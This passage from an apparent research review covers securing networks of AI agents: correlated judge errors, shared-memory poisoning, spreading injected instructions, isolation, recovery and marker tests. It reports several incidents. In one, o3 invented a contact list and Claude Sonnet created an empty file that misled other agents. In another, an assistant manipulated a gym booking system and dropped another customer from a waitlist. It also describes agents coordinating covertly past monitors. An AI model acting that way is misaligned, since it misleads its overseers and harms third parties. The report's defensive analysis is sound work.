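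Copies of a single model are worse still. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked models for rough numerical estimates. On one set of questions, the errors in separate answers correlated at 0.91 when they came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different ones. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked wrong answers to medical questions about images. For each model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if it had written that answer itself, even in a fresh session with the author's identity hidden. Using a copy of the hub as a reviewer does not remove this bias, even if the copy starts with a clean conversation.

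Adding more checkers soon stops helping. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, they count as about k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes. At the measured correlation of 0.39, the nine judges counted as 2.2 votes, and even a hundred would count as less than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while nine independent judges with the same error rates would be right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases. *SynthAVE* (2026) similarly estimated that 21 judges of product labels counted as 2.6 votes.

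Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

A different model can still be worth using as a reviewer. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a strong model from another company found 56.7%. Two reviews by the outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come as much from the reviewer's ability as from using a different model. A cheap outside model was no better than the original one.

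Giving a checker different evidence probably makes it more independent than using a different model. If a worker and its judge read the same outdated price list, they will agree on the wrong price even if different companies trained them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a payments test in which a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety. A checker for the hub should therefore run the program, query the original database or ask the user, rather than only reread the hub's reasoning. The operator should also measure how often the checker accepts the hub's actual errors, because a checker with high overall accuracy can still miss many of them.

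### Who may write to shared memory

Shared memory can undo the separation between cells. If all twelve agents read one file and act on it, a bad entry can reach all of them even when no messages pass between cells. The figure of 4.8 applies only if there is no such file.

Keeping all memory local limits this damage, but agents then can't learn from each other, and an operator has twelve sets of files to clean. A central gatekeeper can check each entry and keep old versions, but it becomes another hub to protect. As a compromise, agents can write freely to their own notes, while a separate program or person approves the entries they propose for the shared file. Standing instructions should be read-only for agents, since the self-copying instructions studied by Papadopoulos and colleagues spread mainly through agents that had saved them in their standing instructions.

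Reid and colleagues describe how an unchecked file misled agents in the AI Village, a public experiment where models from several companies share a digital workspace. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look it up, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Although the group mixed models from different companies and people repeatedly told the agents there was no list, four of them spent four days looking for it.

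A label showing who created the file, and from what source, would have made the deception easier to detect. Reid and colleagues also suggest regularly checking shared facts against an outside source. This is essential because, in Cao and Dou's tests, labels alone helped unsupported claims spread further with their meaning intact.

### Who may isolate an agent

The agents nearest a suspect can react first, but they may be mistaken or lying. A central controller can compare their reports and revoke the suspect's access everywhere at once, but a corrupt controller can remove any agent.

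These strengths suggest splitting the power to isolate a suspect. Any agent may stop dealing with a suspect and report it, but only a controller outside the working team may cut the suspect off from everyone. The controller should not be the hub, because the hub might itself be the suspect. The controller can pause an agent after one credible report, but can remove it only after a second source confirms the problem. A pause limits the damage from a false accusation because the agent keeps its files and can return.

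Reid and colleagues suggest that shutting down an agent should automatically shut down its sub-agents, and that each sub-agent should have a time limit in case the shutdown signal fails to arrive. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends denying agents write access to logs so that a misbehaving agent can't alter the evidence.

A person should be able to overrule the controller, but reviewers facing a stream of approval requests tire and start approving by reflex. Reid and colleagues therefore propose a maximum load per reviewer, beyond which the system slows down or pauses less important agents. Even a monitor that never tired would miss some attacks, because, as Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn, agents can coordinate through messages that look harmless to an observer who reads all of them.

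### How work resumes

After isolating a bad member, the operator has to return the network to a sound state. With a central record of saved versions, the operator can restore all the agents to the same moment, but this discards good work by agents that were never affected. Restoring one cell at a time lets the others keep working, though a restored cell can pick up the fault again from one that is still affected.

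A cautious approach is to disconnect every agent that may have read the bad material, then restore its files from before the first bad entry, replace its passwords and keys, and reconnect it only after a check. This depends on logs that show when the first bad entry appeared. While those agents are disconnected, others can take over urgent tasks, as in the energy community.

Restoring files does not reverse actions in the outside world. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an AI assistant that manipulated a gym's booking system to reserve classes for its user. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not add them back. For actions that cannot be undone, a delay or an approval step beforehand is more useful than a recovery plan.

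### Controls within one organisation and across several

The framework by Reid and colleagues sorts controls by who can apply them. A company that runs every agent in a network can apply all of them itself. If several organisations connect their agents under agreed rules, each can still control only its own, and the agreement or a shared platform has to supply the rest. The table sets some of the main controls beside the experimental evidence:

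| Problem | What an organisation can do alone | What partners have to do together | Evidence |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Errors passing between agents | Use fixed message formats and check work at each handover | Agree on what terms mean and have the platform enforce formats | Checking claims kept most results clean in the tests by Xie and colleagues, which did not cover fixed formats |
| Injected instructions | Filter text, reword messages and limit permissions | Use monitored channels and tag each item with its origin | Restricting commands stopped AgentWorm's harmful action but barely slowed its spread |
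| Agents that keep running | Shut down sub-agents with their parent and set time limits | Share a register of identities and set automatic halts | Central and local isolation both repaired plans in the simulated energy community |
| Finding the culprit | Log every agent's messages and actions | Sign records and join them in a log that nobody can secretly alter | In the design by Laws and colleagues, signatures expose conflicting messages but leave some disputes open |
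| Unauthorised deals | Have a person review large commitments | Add a waiting period before deals take effect | None of the experiments covered this |

Reid and colleagues suggest these controls but leave each organisation to weigh them against its risks and costs. The evidence they cite mostly shows that the problems are real. One study traced about a third of failures in multi-agent systems to poor coordination between agents, which makes fixed formats a sensible idea but does not show how many failures they would prevent. Rewording messages, another suggested control, had mixed results against AgentWorm and the mind viruses.

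Official guidance gives much of the same advice, also without testing it. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, and to extend their access gradually. It recommends a central service that checks permission for every request, alongside several independent monitoring systems that cross-check agents' reports and system logs. The central service is itself a hub and needs the same protection as any other hub. Following the advice to have several agents approve an action gives little protection if they all run on the same model.

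The US standards agency NIST is adapting SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to AI systems. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST's concept paper includes networks of several agents among the uses the adapted controls would cover.

### Testing with a harmless marker

An operator can test how a network behaves by planting a harmless marker, such as a made-up word or a trivial false claim about the office printer. The test needs an isolated copy of the network with the same models, permissions and files.

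1. Run ordinary work without a marker, and record how much the agents finish and how many of them the defences cut off.
2. Plant a marker at the hub, at a leaf and in shared memory, in separate runs. Use a new marker each time, so that leftovers from one run cannot affect the next.
3. Count the agents whose messages, work or files repeat the marker or rely on it. This is its reach.
4. Time how long it takes from planting the marker until the last route for spreading it is closed.
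5. Count the good agents that the defences cut off. In some runs, have a leaf falsely accuse one.
6. Restore the network, let it work for a while, and check whether the marker returns.

The results can replace the guesses in the twelve-agent example, especially the one-in-ten chance that the hub passes on a leaf's fault. But if the marker never gets past the hub in 20 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 runs in which the marker never gets past.

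Reid and colleagues also suggest injecting ordinary faults, such as missing sub-agents, late replies and contradictory tool results. They further suggest adding known errors to the human reviewers' queue to see how many the reviewers catch. When several organisations are involved, they need to run these tests jointly, because none can realistically simulate the others' agents.

A made-up word, like the codeword in the tests by Xie and colleagues, may spread further than a false claim would. But it isn't designed to persuade anyone or avoid detection, so an attacker's message may spread further still. After the marker test, the operator should therefore have a team try to defeat the defences. The operator should repeat both tests after changing a model, a permission or a link, since any of these changes can alter how readily the hub passes on a fault.
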